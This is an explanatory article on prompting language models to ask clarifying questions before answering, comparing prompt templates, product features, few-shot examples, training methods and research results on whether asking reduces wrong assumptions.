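Not every template should include all seven clauses. Here are three shorter templates, applied to the request "Write a letter to my landlord about the heating". The replies are illustrative, not actual model output.

The first template makes the model ask every time:

> Before you write anything, ask me the three questions whose answers matter most. Wait for my reply, then write.

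For the landlord letter, the model should ask questions before drafting, such as "How long has the heating been off? Have you told your landlord, and when? What do you want to happen?" If the tenant answers that the heating has been off for three weeks, that two emails went unanswered and that she wants a repair by Friday, the letter should include all three facts. The model may still assume that she lives in England, because the template has no clause about assumptions. If her first message had contained everything the letter needed, this template would still make the model ask three unnecessary questions.

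The second is conditional:

> If you lack a fact that would change what the result asks for or relies on, ask me up to two questions in one message, with suggested answers. Otherwise, write it now. I can reply "skip". After I reply, write it without asking again, and list anything you assumed.

The model should now ask what she wants (a repair, a lower rent, the cost of a heater, something else) and whether she has complained before (no, once, several times). It should not ask about tone or length. If she answers only the first question, it should write the letter without mentioning earlier complaints and add below it: "I assumed that you rent in England and that this is your first written notice." She might instead have begun with "I rent in Leeds. The heating has been off since November 14, and my landlord ignored two emails. Write a firm one-page letter asking for a repair within a week."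 The model should then write the letter at once, but it may not, because Qwen3.5-27B often asked questions about complete requests.

The third template rules out questions:

> Do not ask me anything. Write the best version you can now. Below it, list up to five things you assumed, starting with the one that would matter most if it were wrong.

The tenant should get a letter immediately, followed by a list of assumptions such as "You rent in England. You have not complained in writing before. The heating has been off for about a week. You want a repair, not money." She can reply "three weeks, and I've emailed twice" and get a new version. This takes about as much typing as answering questions would have, but she already has a letter to look at, and she doesn't need to reply if the list is right. The order of the list matters because people may read only the first line or two.

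The first template makes sense mainly where requests almost never arrive complete, as may be true at the housing charity. The second fits work where a wrong guess could do serious harm, and the third fits work where it would do little.

### Where to put the instruction, and how long it lasts

A user who adds the template to a single message decides each time whether questions are worth having. But the user has to know about the template and remember to add it.

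Some chat services let users save instructions that apply to all their conversations. Users then don't have to remember to add the template each time, but it also applies to requests it wasn't meant for. If a user saves the first template, the model asks three questions before converting ounces to grams. Only a conditional template is suitable as a saved instruction, and even that may lead the model to ask many unnecessary questions.

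A developer can adapt the wording of a system prompt to the requests that an application gets and test it before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping the part of the prompt about an assistant's "collaboration style" short. That part covers when the assistant asks questions and when it makes assumptions. A system prompt helps chatbot novices most, but users may find its questions hard to avoid. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so if the charity's prompt says "always ask three questions", a tenant who types "please just write it" may get the questions anyway. Permission to skip the questions is therefore more important in a system prompt than in a prompt that she wrote herself.

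An instruction in a single message has to work only for the next reply or two, but saved instructions and system prompts still have to work at the tenth request. Models tend to follow instructions less well as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (2026) found a steady decline over 50 turns, even when the model had only one rule to follow. The best model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in accuracy in three of the settings. When the researchers added or replaced rules at random points, the models lost 27% on average. *DIAL* (2026) found a decline within ten turns when an instruction to bring a certain concept into the replies appeared only in the first message.

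*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one earlier study in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and another in which they gradually returned to their default way of replying. One proposed cause is that the original instruction has less influence as more text follows it. If a model given an ask-first prompt returned to its default, it would go back to guessing instead of asking.

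These studies tested rules about content, style and character, not instructions to ask questions. By the tenth request, a model has learned a lot about the tenant and should need to ask less, so a researcher who counted questions per turn could easily mistake the decline for drift. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to leave a new detail out of a late request and see whether the model asks about it. A user who doesn't want to rely on an old instruction can paste the template in again with the new request.

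### Products with questions built in

Some products ask clarifying questions without any template from the user. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's deep research. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a smaller model first asks about the user's goals, preferences and limits. A model then rewrites the request and the answers as a detailed prompt for the research model. Asking early makes sense here because the research can take tens of minutes, and a wrong assumption could waste all of it.

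The questions come from the first step, not the research model, so developers who use that model in their own applications get neither the questions nor the rewriting. According to OpenAI, the model is meant to be given a complete prompt and starts on whatever it gets. Two products built on the same research model can therefore handle the same vague request quite differently.

OpenAI gives developers a sample prompt for adding a clarifying step before the research. It tells the model to gather all the information the research needs while staying concise, to use lists where they help, and not to ask for anything unnecessary or already provided. It also tells the model not to do the research itself. Of the seven clauses, the sample includes a relevance test and a clear division between asking and working, but it doesn't set a number of questions or let the model skip asking. This makes it close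 to an always-ask template, although OpenAI notes that developers can leave the step out when a prompt is detailed enough.

The sample prompt for the rewriting step instead tells the model not to invent details the user hasn't given. The model should say that a missing detail is open, and the researcher should then accept all possibilities. This works for a report on surfboards, which can cover several price ranges, but it would not work for the landlord letter, which needs a specific request.

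According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the model "may ask clarifying questions" and then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit before the work starts. The user can also interrupt the research to change its focus. An editable plan serves much the same purpose as a list of stated assumptions, except that the user sees it before the model does any research.

Anthropic's agent kit, which developers use to make applications in which Claude carries out tasks, includes a tool named AskUserQuestion. Claude can call it when a task could be done in several ways. Each call contains one to four questions, each with two to four suggested answers. The developer's application shows them to the user and sends the user's choices back to Claude. Claude writes the questions, and the developer can't add any to the same call.

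Claude stops work until it gets a reply, and the kit sets no time limit. Anthropic says these questions are especially common in plan mode, where Claude studies a project and proposes a plan before changing anything. The kit sets the form of the questions and the number per call, while Claude decides when to ask and how many calls to make.

Anthropic recommends that developers add an "Other" option with a text box, because the suggested answers won't always include what the user wants. Developers who restrict Claude to a short list of tools have to include this one for Claude to ask questions through it. Subagents, the helpers to which Claude can hand part of a job, can't use the tool to ask the user about missing information.

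In its guidance for GPT-6.2, OpenAI describes how a model with a suitable tool can send a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. For the tenant, it could look up the rules on heating repairs while it waits to hear how long she has been cold. Otherwise, OpenAI advises developers to have the model make reasonable assumptions that are easy to reverse, state them and carry on. Another OpenAI guide suggests telling the model to finish the work the user has already authorized before it asks anything. This advice leans toward the third template, and it suits agents that can do a lot of useful work before they need the missing information.

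### Advice based on one person's experience

*GPT-6 Astra asks questions more often and listens better to instructions*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, passes on advice that AI architect Maksym Valin took from OpenAI's guide to the model and posted on LinkedIn. Valin noted that the model is more likely than before to ask when it lacks important information, and that old or contradictory instructions can affect it more strongly.

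If this is right, a template written for a model that rarely asked questions could make a newer one ask too many. This is most likely with saved instructions, since people tend to forget what they put there. But the article reports one person's reading of a company's guide and gives no count of how often the model asks.

People who recommend an ask-first prompt from personal experience have usually tried it on requests with something missing. Such tests can show that the prompt produces good questions, but they rarely show how often it produces needless ones. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found the weakness in their prompt only because they also ran it on complete requests. Anyone can run the same check on a small scale by giving the model five requests that lack something important and five that lack nothing, each in a new conversation, and counting the questions in each group.

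## Can examples in the prompt teach a model when to ask?

A model given few-shot examples that include clarifying questions can copy both the form of the questions and how often they occur. Users usually want it to copy the form, but copying the frequency helps only if the examples also show why some requests get a question and others don't.

### Four examples for letter-writing

Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters could put the four examples below in the prompt. In two of them the request lacks something important and the chatbot asks a single question, and in the other two the request is complete and the chatbot writes the letter at once.

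| Request | Reply |
|---|---|
| Write to Leo's teacher about Friday. | What do you want to tell the teacher about Friday? |
| Write a two-line note thanking my neighbor Sam for feeding the cat. From Dana. | Dear Sam, thank you so much for feeding the cat. Dana |
| Write to my gym. I joined in March last year on a twelve-month contract, my number is 4471, and I've hardly been since I hurt my knee. Sign it Dana Reed. | What do you want the gym to do: cancel your membership, pause it, refund you, or something else? |
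| Write to my gym and cancel my membership from January 31. My number is 4471, and my twelve-month contract ended in March. Sign it Dana Reed. | Please cancel my membership (number 4471) from January 31. My twelve-month contract ended in March. Dana Reed |

The two gym requests contain similar facts, but only the second includes what Dana wants, so the pair shows what makes a question necessary. One incomplete request is long and one complete request is short. If both incomplete requests were short and both complete ones long, the model could learn to ask about every short request. Both questions are about the user's aim, not tone.

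Given this set, a model should respond to the bare landlord request with something like "What do you want your landlord to do about the heating?" But it may copy the subject of the example questions as well as their form. If the tenant has asked for a repair but hasn't said how long the heating has been off, no example covers her case, so the model may guess how long or ask about her aim even though she has already stated it.

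### When every example is a question

A user who wants clarifying questions may include only examples in which the model asks one. These examples can show what good questions look like, but none shows a request that the model should simply answer. The easiest pattern to copy is to ask every time, which leads the model to ask unnecessary questions.

Researchers do not seem to have directly tested how an imbalance in the prompt's examples affects when a model asks clarifying questions, but they have tested similar imbalances in other tasks. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), a model judged whether reasoning steps were correct after seeing examples of which 66 to 95% were correct steps. In one comparison, few-shot prompting caught only 42 of 104 wrong steps, while another method using the same examples caught 93. *BiasICL* (2025) found that models reading medical images gave positive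 diagnoses more often when the examples included more positive cases, and that the relationship was nearly linear.

A mild imbalance between examples that ask and examples that answer may not matter. *Beyond Performance* (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models eight examples per task and found that, for most tasks, uneven labels had little effect unless the imbalance was extreme. A set in which every example asks a question is as imbalanced as possible, so it is likely to make a model ask too often, though not certain to. In *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025), most models moved toward the only label they saw, but GPT-3.5 Turbo moved away from it.

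The order of examples may matter too. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) describes earlier findings that models favor the most common label and the labels nearest the end of the prompt. For this reason, the letter-writing set ends with a finished letter. A user whose model still guesses too often could move an example with a clarifying question to the end.

### CLAM: sorting requests first

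Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) used examples in *CLAM* to teach a model when to ask. They worked mainly with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and split the task into four steps.

1. The model reads five sample questions, two labeled ambiguous and three labeled clear, and then labels the user's question. In one pair of samples, a question about the first woman to fly solo across "this ocean" is ambiguous, and the same question about "the Atlantic" is clear.
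2. If the label is "clear", the model answers. If it is "ambiguous", the program adds a line ending "I have to ask the following clarifying question", and the model completes it.
3. The user replies.
4. The model answers the original question, using the whole exchange.

The test used 400 trivia questions and a simulated user who knew the full version of each one. The researchers made half the questions ambiguous by replacing a name with a pronoun or a specific term with a general one, as in "Where in England was she born?" In one of their two accuracy measures, a correct answer to a clear question counted as only 0.8 if the model had asked for clarification first.

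| Method | Correct answers (%) | Score with penalty for needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Always ask | 53.5 | 48.3 |
| CLAM | 54.8 | 54.4 |

Always asking was almost as accurate as CLAM, so the examples mainly helped the model avoid needless questions. The two sets of scores imply that the always-ask method requested needless clarification on 105 clear questions that it then answered correctly, compared with 7 for CLAM.

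But the test made it easy to decide when to ask. The missing information left a visible sign in the wording, such as a pronoun with nobody to refer to, and the labeled examples had the same kind of flaw. The landlord request has no such sign. The plain instruction might also work much better today than it did in that test, since a single sentence of permission was enough to make Qwen3.5-27B ask often. CLAM's results are mainly of historical interest, though *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) still used CLAM's labeled examples as a baseline.

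### Instructions, examples and written-out reasoning

In *Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2023) later tried examples on harder material and compared them with having the model write out its reasoning before it decides. They tested three prompts, each with no examples and with one. The first simply told the model to respond, the second let it choose between answering and asking, and the third told it to analyze whether the question was ambiguous before choosing.

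The table gives results for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, on questions about general texts and about finance. The decision score is an F1 score from 0 to 100 that measures how well the model recognizes when clarification is needed. Human raters judged whether its clarifying questions would help resolve the ambiguity.

| Prompt | Examples | Decision, general | Helpful questions, general (%) | Decision, finance | Helpful questions, finance (%) |
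|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | 0 | – | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Respond | 1 | – | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Choose | 0 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Choose | 1 | 20.4 | 23.5 | 17.7 | 12.5 |
| Reason, then choose | 0 | 23.8 | 32.4 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Reason, then choose | 1 | 27.9 | 45.9 | 27.7 | 35.8 |

When the prompt already mentioned asking, adding one example made the questions more helpful in all four comparisons but improved the decision about whether to ask in only one. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, improved on both measures when it reasoned first and had an example, but its scores started very low. Reasoning helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more than the example did. A system trained on the finance material scored 86.9 for the decision, far above any of the prompts.

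Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, found a similar split with a wider range of ambiguity. Their test includes names the model cannot know, instructions that contradict their own examples, and requests such as "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", which leave out her tastes. They gave each model either no examples or two chosen at random, one ambiguous and one clear. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

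| Prompt | Correctly labeled as ambiguous or clear (%) | Helpful questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 54.3 | 46.5 |
| Written-out reasoning | 57.4 | 50.5 |
| Two examples | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Reasoning and two examples | 53.6 | 53.3 |

Half the requests were ambiguous, so guessing would get about 50% of the labels right. Two examples improved the questions but made the labels slightly worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 12 examples to label requests better than it did with none. The researchers suggest it learned superficial patterns from the examples. Two random examples also can't illustrate eight kinds of ambiguity, which probably explains much of the difference from CLAM.

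Not every model's questions improved either. With two examples and no written-out reasoning, the share of Llama 2 13B's questions that were helpful fell from 35% to 19%.

### What newer models change

Newer models still tend to answer first. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ambiguous requests, without examples or any hint that something was unclear, and found that models usually tried to resolve the request in the first turn. Labeling has improved only a little in the open models that *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) tested on CLAMBER's requests. Without examples, seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, labeled 53 to 62% of the requests correctly. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026.

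Ta and colleagues recently tested a sample dialogue directly. In it, a user asks where the City-County Building is, the assistant asks which city, the user replies, and the assistant answers. With this example in the prompt, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 0.95 questions per conversation, down from 1.07. It identified the simulated user's meaning 69.3% of the time, down from 71.1%. The model may have copied the dialogue's brevity, but the prompt also warned against repeated questions, which could have had the same effect. All the test requests were ambiguous, so the results don't show whether the example reduced needless questions.

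Reasoning has not solved the problem. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, on sentences where it was sometimes unclear whom a pronoun referred to. The model detected 73 to 84% of the ambiguous cases, depending on the prompt, but correctly answered only 36 to 42% of the clear ones. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), many models favored one label when they didn't reason first. Writing out their reasoning raised most models' scores on a measure that weights both labels equally, but lowered their overall accuracy.

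Current models do much better when someone has already told them that information is missing. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models a list of ambiguity types with examples. At least 83% of the types each model named were correct, and 92% were for Claude. But the researchers had planted three ambiguities in every task and told the models to find exactly three, whereas a model answering a tenant's request isn't told how many details are missing.

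### Training a model to ask

Developers can train a model to ask questions instead of putting examples in its prompt. They can train it on how later turns of a conversation go, or on a large collection of sample questions. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, took the second approach for a programming assistant. They had GPT-4o-mini write 9,969 vague programming requests with matching questions, and used them to train Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. A separate program, trained on 4,161 more synthetic examples, decided whether a request needed a question and was right 73% of the time.

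Computing students with two to four years of coding experience compared the trained model's questions with those the same model produced from a prompt. Across 100 requests, they preferred the trained model's questions in 68% of cases for precision and focus, 53% for how easily they could use the question to rewrite the request, and 45% for fit with the programming task. Many of the remaining ratings for fit were ties.

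This is limited evidence that training works better than examples. The paper is inconsistent about whether the prompted version had one example or none. Gemma 3 1B is also much smaller than the models most people use, and CLAMBER's smaller models often handled examples badly. The students rated questions about other people's requests without having to answer them. Every request was vague, so the comparison covers what to ask but not when. In a second study, students preferred the full system's final answers to those of a system that asked no questions, but a model had written the user's replies.

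### Disagreement as a signal to ask

Instead of learning from examples when to ask, a program can measure how uncertain a request leaves the models that read it. To build training data this way, Yang and colleagues had five different models answer the same request and then grouped answers with the same meaning. They measured the disagreement as entropy:

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all five models give the same answer, E is 0. If one model's answer differs from the other four, E is about 0.50. The researchers set the threshold for asking at 0.45, so one differing answer is enough to trigger a question.

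Models can agree even when a request is incomplete. Five models might all write the tenant a polite request for a repair, and E would be 0 even though each had guessed what she wanted. The researchers therefore had another model judge whether each request lacked essential information. The two checks disagreed on 52% of the training requests, and a further model settled those cases.

Yang and colleagues also used disagreement to choose which question to ask. A model wrote three candidate questions with simulated replies, and the five models answered the request again after each question and reply. The program kept the question that reduced E the most. In one of their tests, a model trained with this step asked about the right missing detail 55% of the time, compared with 43% for a model trained without it.

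They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 requests prepared in this way, so that it could decide whether to ask without running five other models. It labeled 65% of CLAMBER's requests correctly, up from 55% before training. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% on a second set and from 79% to 87% on a third. However, 88% of the requests in the third set needed a question, so a model that always asked would have done slightly better. Yang and colleagues did not give the untrained models examples, so their results don't show that training beats a good few-shot prompt.

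Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that a program should compare the possible meanings of a question, not the answers. Answers can agree even when meanings differ. For example, the same building may be the world's tallest whether height is measured to the highest floor or to the tip. Answers can also differ when a question is clear but the model doesn't know the subject.

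In their method, a model lists ways to make the request more specific. For "When did the series The Office end?", these include specifying the American or the British series. A model then merges the requests that mean the same thing and can estimate how likely each meaning is. The program calculates entropy from those probabilities instead of from a set of answers. Two equally likely meanings give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.20. With a threshold between these values, the program would ask in the first case and answer in the second.

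Nahum and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B. They measured how often an ambiguous request scored higher than a clear one, where guessing would give 50%. Their method, which compares meanings, averaged 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best method based on answers. It also generally worked better than asking a model directly whether a request was ambiguous, but it is still a weak way to decide when to ask a clarifying question.

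A model can write a clarifying question more easily once it has the possible meanings. In *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), researchers gave GPT-3.5 the interpretations and a few examples, and it wrote the questions. A user could try a simple version of this in a prompt: "List three different letters I might want. If they ask my landlord for different things, ask me which one I mean. Otherwise, write the letter." This might reveal the choice between a repair and a lower rent, but it could still miss a fact such as how long the heating has been off.

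### What to leave to examples

Examples are most useful for controlling the form of a reply. *LittleLearner* (2026) gave worked solutions of different lengths as examples to a small model trained on elementary school material. The model matched their length in its own solutions, but it still solved only about 6% of problems beyond fifth grade, the same as without examples. Examples probably control tone too, although none of these experiments measured it. A developer who wants friendlier questions can rewrite the two questions in the letter-writing set in a friendlier tone.

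Examples are much less reliable for helping a model judge whether a request is missing anything. Each one shows only the result of a judgment about a different request, and the model still has to work out what the new one lacks. Examples can also change which meaning the model assumes without making it ask. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a Russian question about how long crows sit on their eggs that could be read in several ways. Without examples, the model gave the number of eggs. After an example about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season, and after two short examples it gave the incubation time, which was the intended meaning.

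The developer of the housing charity's chatbot should therefore rely on a written rule about missing details to control when the model asks. A few mixed examples can show the model how to word the question.

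## Does asking first reduce wrong assumptions and improve the answer?

A prompt can make a model ask questions, but this helps the user only if the model asks about the right missing information and uses the replies. In tests with simulated users, asking first usually reduced wrong assumptions and improved results, with large gains in software projects. In other tests, models did worse when they had the option to ask, or when they received the facts over several messages.

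### Counting wrong assumptions

Researchers can count a model's wrong assumptions only if they know what the request left out. They usually take a complete request, remove some details, and keep those details as an answer key of hidden requirements. The model being tested can't see the key, but the simulated user who answers its questions can. After each reply, a judge, usually another model, records which hidden requirements the conversation has revealed.

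The landlord letter has six. Suppose the model asks how long the heating has been off, what the landlord's name is, and what the tenant wants. Two of the three questions each uncover one hidden requirement:

effective question rate = useful questions / all questions = 2/3

coverage = requirements uncovered / all hidden requirements = 2/6

The model still has to guess to fill four gaps. The question about the landlord's name counts as useless because the name isn't on the key, even though a letter needs a name.

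These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the model asks three more questions and only one uncovers something. Its effective question rate falls to 3/6 because two of the new questions were wasted, but its coverage rises to 3/6, so it has less left to guess.

Neither number measures whether the letter is right. A judge can measure this by giving each hidden requirement 1 point if the result meets it, 0 if the result leaves it out and −1 if the result contradicts it, then averaging the scores. Suppose the letter uses both of the tenant's answers, happens to assume the right country, doesn't mention earlier notice, and gets the tone and length wrong. It scores (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. This alignment score measures how many wrong assumptions reached the result, but it doesn't show how the model avoided the others, because a lucky guess scores the same as an answered question.

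### Large gains in software projects

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested six models on 341 software projects (140 games, 101 websites and 100 small apps). Each project had an average of 193 requirements, which a model reconstructed from existing test material and two of the researchers checked. The opening request was only about ten words long. The model being tested could question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds, and then wrote a document describing what the software should do.

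The simulated user played three types of developer, drawn from records of real developers working with coding agents: an expert who answers precisely and keeps the same goals, a vague user who leaves many details open, and a user who changes their mind during the conversation.

The six models' documents had an average alignment score of 0.21 when the models asked no questions and 0.49 when they asked first. Every model improved. In relative terms, GLM-5.3 gained the least, from about 0.28 to 0.52, and Qwen3-235B gained the most, from about 0.08 to 0.28. The table shows the scores after asking, with the effective question rate averaged over the three types of user.

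| Model | Effective questions (%) | Alignment, expert | Alignment, vague user | Alignment, user who changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.7 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.6 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.3 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

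All six models did worse when the user was vague or changed their mind. On average, 45% of questions to the expert uncovered something, compared with 18% for the vague user and 21% for the user who changed their mind. Even so, the average alignment score with a vague user was 0.43, about twice the score when the models asked no questions.

The models reacted differently to vague answers. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the expert but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague user. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with all users. Stopping early is risky with users who change their minds, because their new requirements often emerged only after several rounds.

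The models with the highest rates of effective questions wrote the worst documents. Persistence explains part of this, since a model that keeps questioning a vague user asks more effective questions but also more ineffective ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol also scored far above Gemini with the expert user, even though both asked questions for only a few rounds. It had the best score without asking questions too, so it was probably better at guessing ordinary requirements and at writing down what it had learned. It may also have had an advantage because the same model played the user.

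When the researchers ran two of the models inside coding agents, better questions again did not lead to better use of the replies. Claude Code and Codex asked more effective questions than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did on their own, but wrote worse documents. With the expert, alignment fell by 15% for Claude Code and 24% for Codex.

Chen and colleagues then had Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, build the software from three starting points. Each type of project has its own scoring method, so scores are comparable only within a row.

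| Type of project | Opening request only | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The middle column separates the effect of asking from the effect of planning. For games, almost two thirds of the total gain came from writing down the requirements before starting, without asking any questions. The share was about a fifth for small apps and a little under a third for websites. Someone who compared an ask-first prompt only with a bare request would wrongly attribute the whole gain to the questions.

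### Many hidden requirements stay hidden

Even when asking questions improves the result, the model can still be guessing at many of the requirements. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many hidden requirements models uncovered across 101 website projects, which had 632 in total, or about six per project. Seven models each acted as an interviewer and could ask up to 20 questions per project, one at a time. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, asked about 11 questions per project and uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 asked nearly 20 and uncovered 13%.

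The models asked about new topics far more often than they followed up on topics the user had already mentioned. When they didn't write out their reasoning, the ratio ranged from 9 to 1 for Gemini 3 Flash to 18 to 1 for GPT-5.2. These ratios are rough, because the published counts include far fewer questions than the average interview lengths imply. The preference may be reasonable, since questions about new topics uncovered something 22 to 51% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 29% for follow-ups. But the low success rate of follow-ups suggests that the models were poor at narrowing down vague statements.

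Letting the models write out their reasoning before each question made single questions better. For GPT-5.2, the share of new-topic questions that uncovered something rose from 22% to 43%. Useful questions also came earlier. Jin and colleagues measured this by giving a useful question in position i a value of

1 / log₂(i + 1),

and dividing the total by what the model would have earned if every question had been useful, up to the number of hidden requirements. In the landlord example, the useful questions come first and third and earn 1 + 0.5, out of a possible 2.13, for a score of 0.70. All seven models scored higher on this measure when they reasoned first.

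However, coverage did not reliably improve, falling for four models and rising for three, mostly by small amounts. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 32% to 19% because it stopped after about six questions instead of 11. GPT-5.2 went from 20 questions to eight and uncovered slightly less. A model that asks better questions can still have to guess just as much if it asks fewer of them.

The models uncovered 1% or less of the requirements about visual style. That would matter little for the tone of a letter, but appearance may be a large part of what someone ordering a website wants.

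The simulated user in this test was designed to reveal a requirement only when a question touched on it. To check whether people behave this way, the researchers replayed 33 interviews with people and compared what the person and the simulated user disclosed at each turn. Agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated user withheld a requirement in 13% of the cases where the person had revealed one.

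Those 33 interviews appear to come from *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), which has the same scenarios and the same number of interviews for each. GPT-4o interviewed students who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. The students typed the answers themselves, but they worked from a written description of an invented business. The researchers scored the interviews against fixed lists of 8 and 12 requirements.

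With a three-sentence prompt, GPT-4o fully uncovered 61% of the requirements and partly uncovered another 13%. With a long prompt of detailed interviewing advice, it uncovered less, although reviewers found fewer mistakes in those interviews. Korn and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's interviews with 18 earlier ones by trained students. Scored on a questionnaire about common mistakes, such as leaving out necessary questions, the model and the students did about equally well. The researchers did not compare how many requirements each uncovered, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o uncovers as many as trained students do.

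GPT-4o's 61% is hard to compare with the 32% that the best model reached with the passive simulated user, because the tests differed. The lists in *LLMREI* were short and general, and coverage also depends on who answers the questions. The students often volunteered information. When GPT-4o asked about staff roles, the student playing the ski resort's owner listed the number of people in each department and what access each group should have.

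### When the option to ask lowers accuracy

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, found that models can do worse when they have the option to ask questions. They turned medical exam questions into conversations. The model first saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with the possible answers, and could either answer or question a simulated patient who had the full record. On average, accuracy was 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when the same models had to answer immediately from the same initial information.

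The models could choose whether to ask, and in most cases they asked nothing, so bad questions can explain only part of the loss. To find the rest, the researchers examined GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on the larger set of questions had dropped from 45.6% to 42.2%. It often asked something the record couldn't answer, and then asked it again. Removing the repeated questions from the transcript raised accuracy by about 2 points. Removing them and rewriting the conversation as a plain paragraph about the patient raised it by 5.7 points, which put GPT-3.5 above its score without questions. So its questions had brought in useful facts, but it used them poorly when they were scattered through a dialogue.

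A separate confidence check also helped. Before each turn, the model rated how sure it was that it could answer, on a five-point scale, and gave a reason. It did this three times, and the program averaged the ratings. If the average was too low, the model had to ask a question. This raised GPT-3.5's score to 50.2%, still below the 55.8% it scored with the full record. With the best version of this check, the larger models also did better than when they answered immediately, but the smaller ones did not.

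The written reason improved the model's questions more than its decisions about when to ask them. In one example, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned liver disease or allergies, then asked about symptoms of liver trouble. A user could try this by adding "First say what you are unsure about, then ask about that" to a prompt, though the study tested the idea only on medical cases.

All of these models are now old, but newer models still have the problem. In tests that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, Huang and colleagues found that models noticed something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, their guesses at the number missing were too low about four times as often as too high. The models could solve these problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so they failed because they asked too little or asked about the wrong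 things.

Models that asked a poor first question but kept looking for relevant facts ended up with enough information nearly as often as models that started well, which is an argument against limiting models to very few questions. In medical tasks where one finding determines which fact to look for next, asking questions in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually had every fact it needed.

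Newer medical systems show that asking questions can work better than guessing. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that follow-up questions chosen to separate the likely diagnoses cut errors by about 48%, compared with a single answer from an incomplete case. *MeDxAgent* (2026) divides the work among four cooperating agents and recovers 52% of the gap between a simpler baseline and a model with full information. However, three of the four agents lowered accuracy when used individually, so adding steps does not always help.

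In *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), every model diagnosed patients less accurately when it had to ask for information than when it read the whole case. The paper simulated consultations from 1,000 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model started with one sentence about the patient and could ask questions or order tests, up to 50 in total. Much of the loss in accuracy came from the questions the models asked, and weaker models closed much of their gap with stronger ones when the right questions were asked. Because the comparison is with the complete case, it doesn't show that the models would have done better by guessing instead of asking.

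### Facts that arrive one at a time

Even when a model asks perfect questions, it receives its instructions in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the answer. They split 600 complete instructions into small parts, and a simulated user revealed at most one part per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

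Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across messages than when the models received the complete instruction at once. When the researchers listed the same parts in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the parts was not the main problem. Performance dropped even when the instruction was split into just two messages.

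The models mainly became less consistent. Their best attempts at an instruction were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. According to Laban and colleagues, this happens because a model writes a full answer before it has the facts, fills the gaps with assumptions, and then builds on that answer when the facts arrive. Long replies make this worse because they contain more assumptions, which the model can later confuse with what the user said. For example, the model might write the tenant a letter that presents the heating problem as news. When she mentions her two ignored emails, it might add them but still open the letter as if the landlord had never heard from her.

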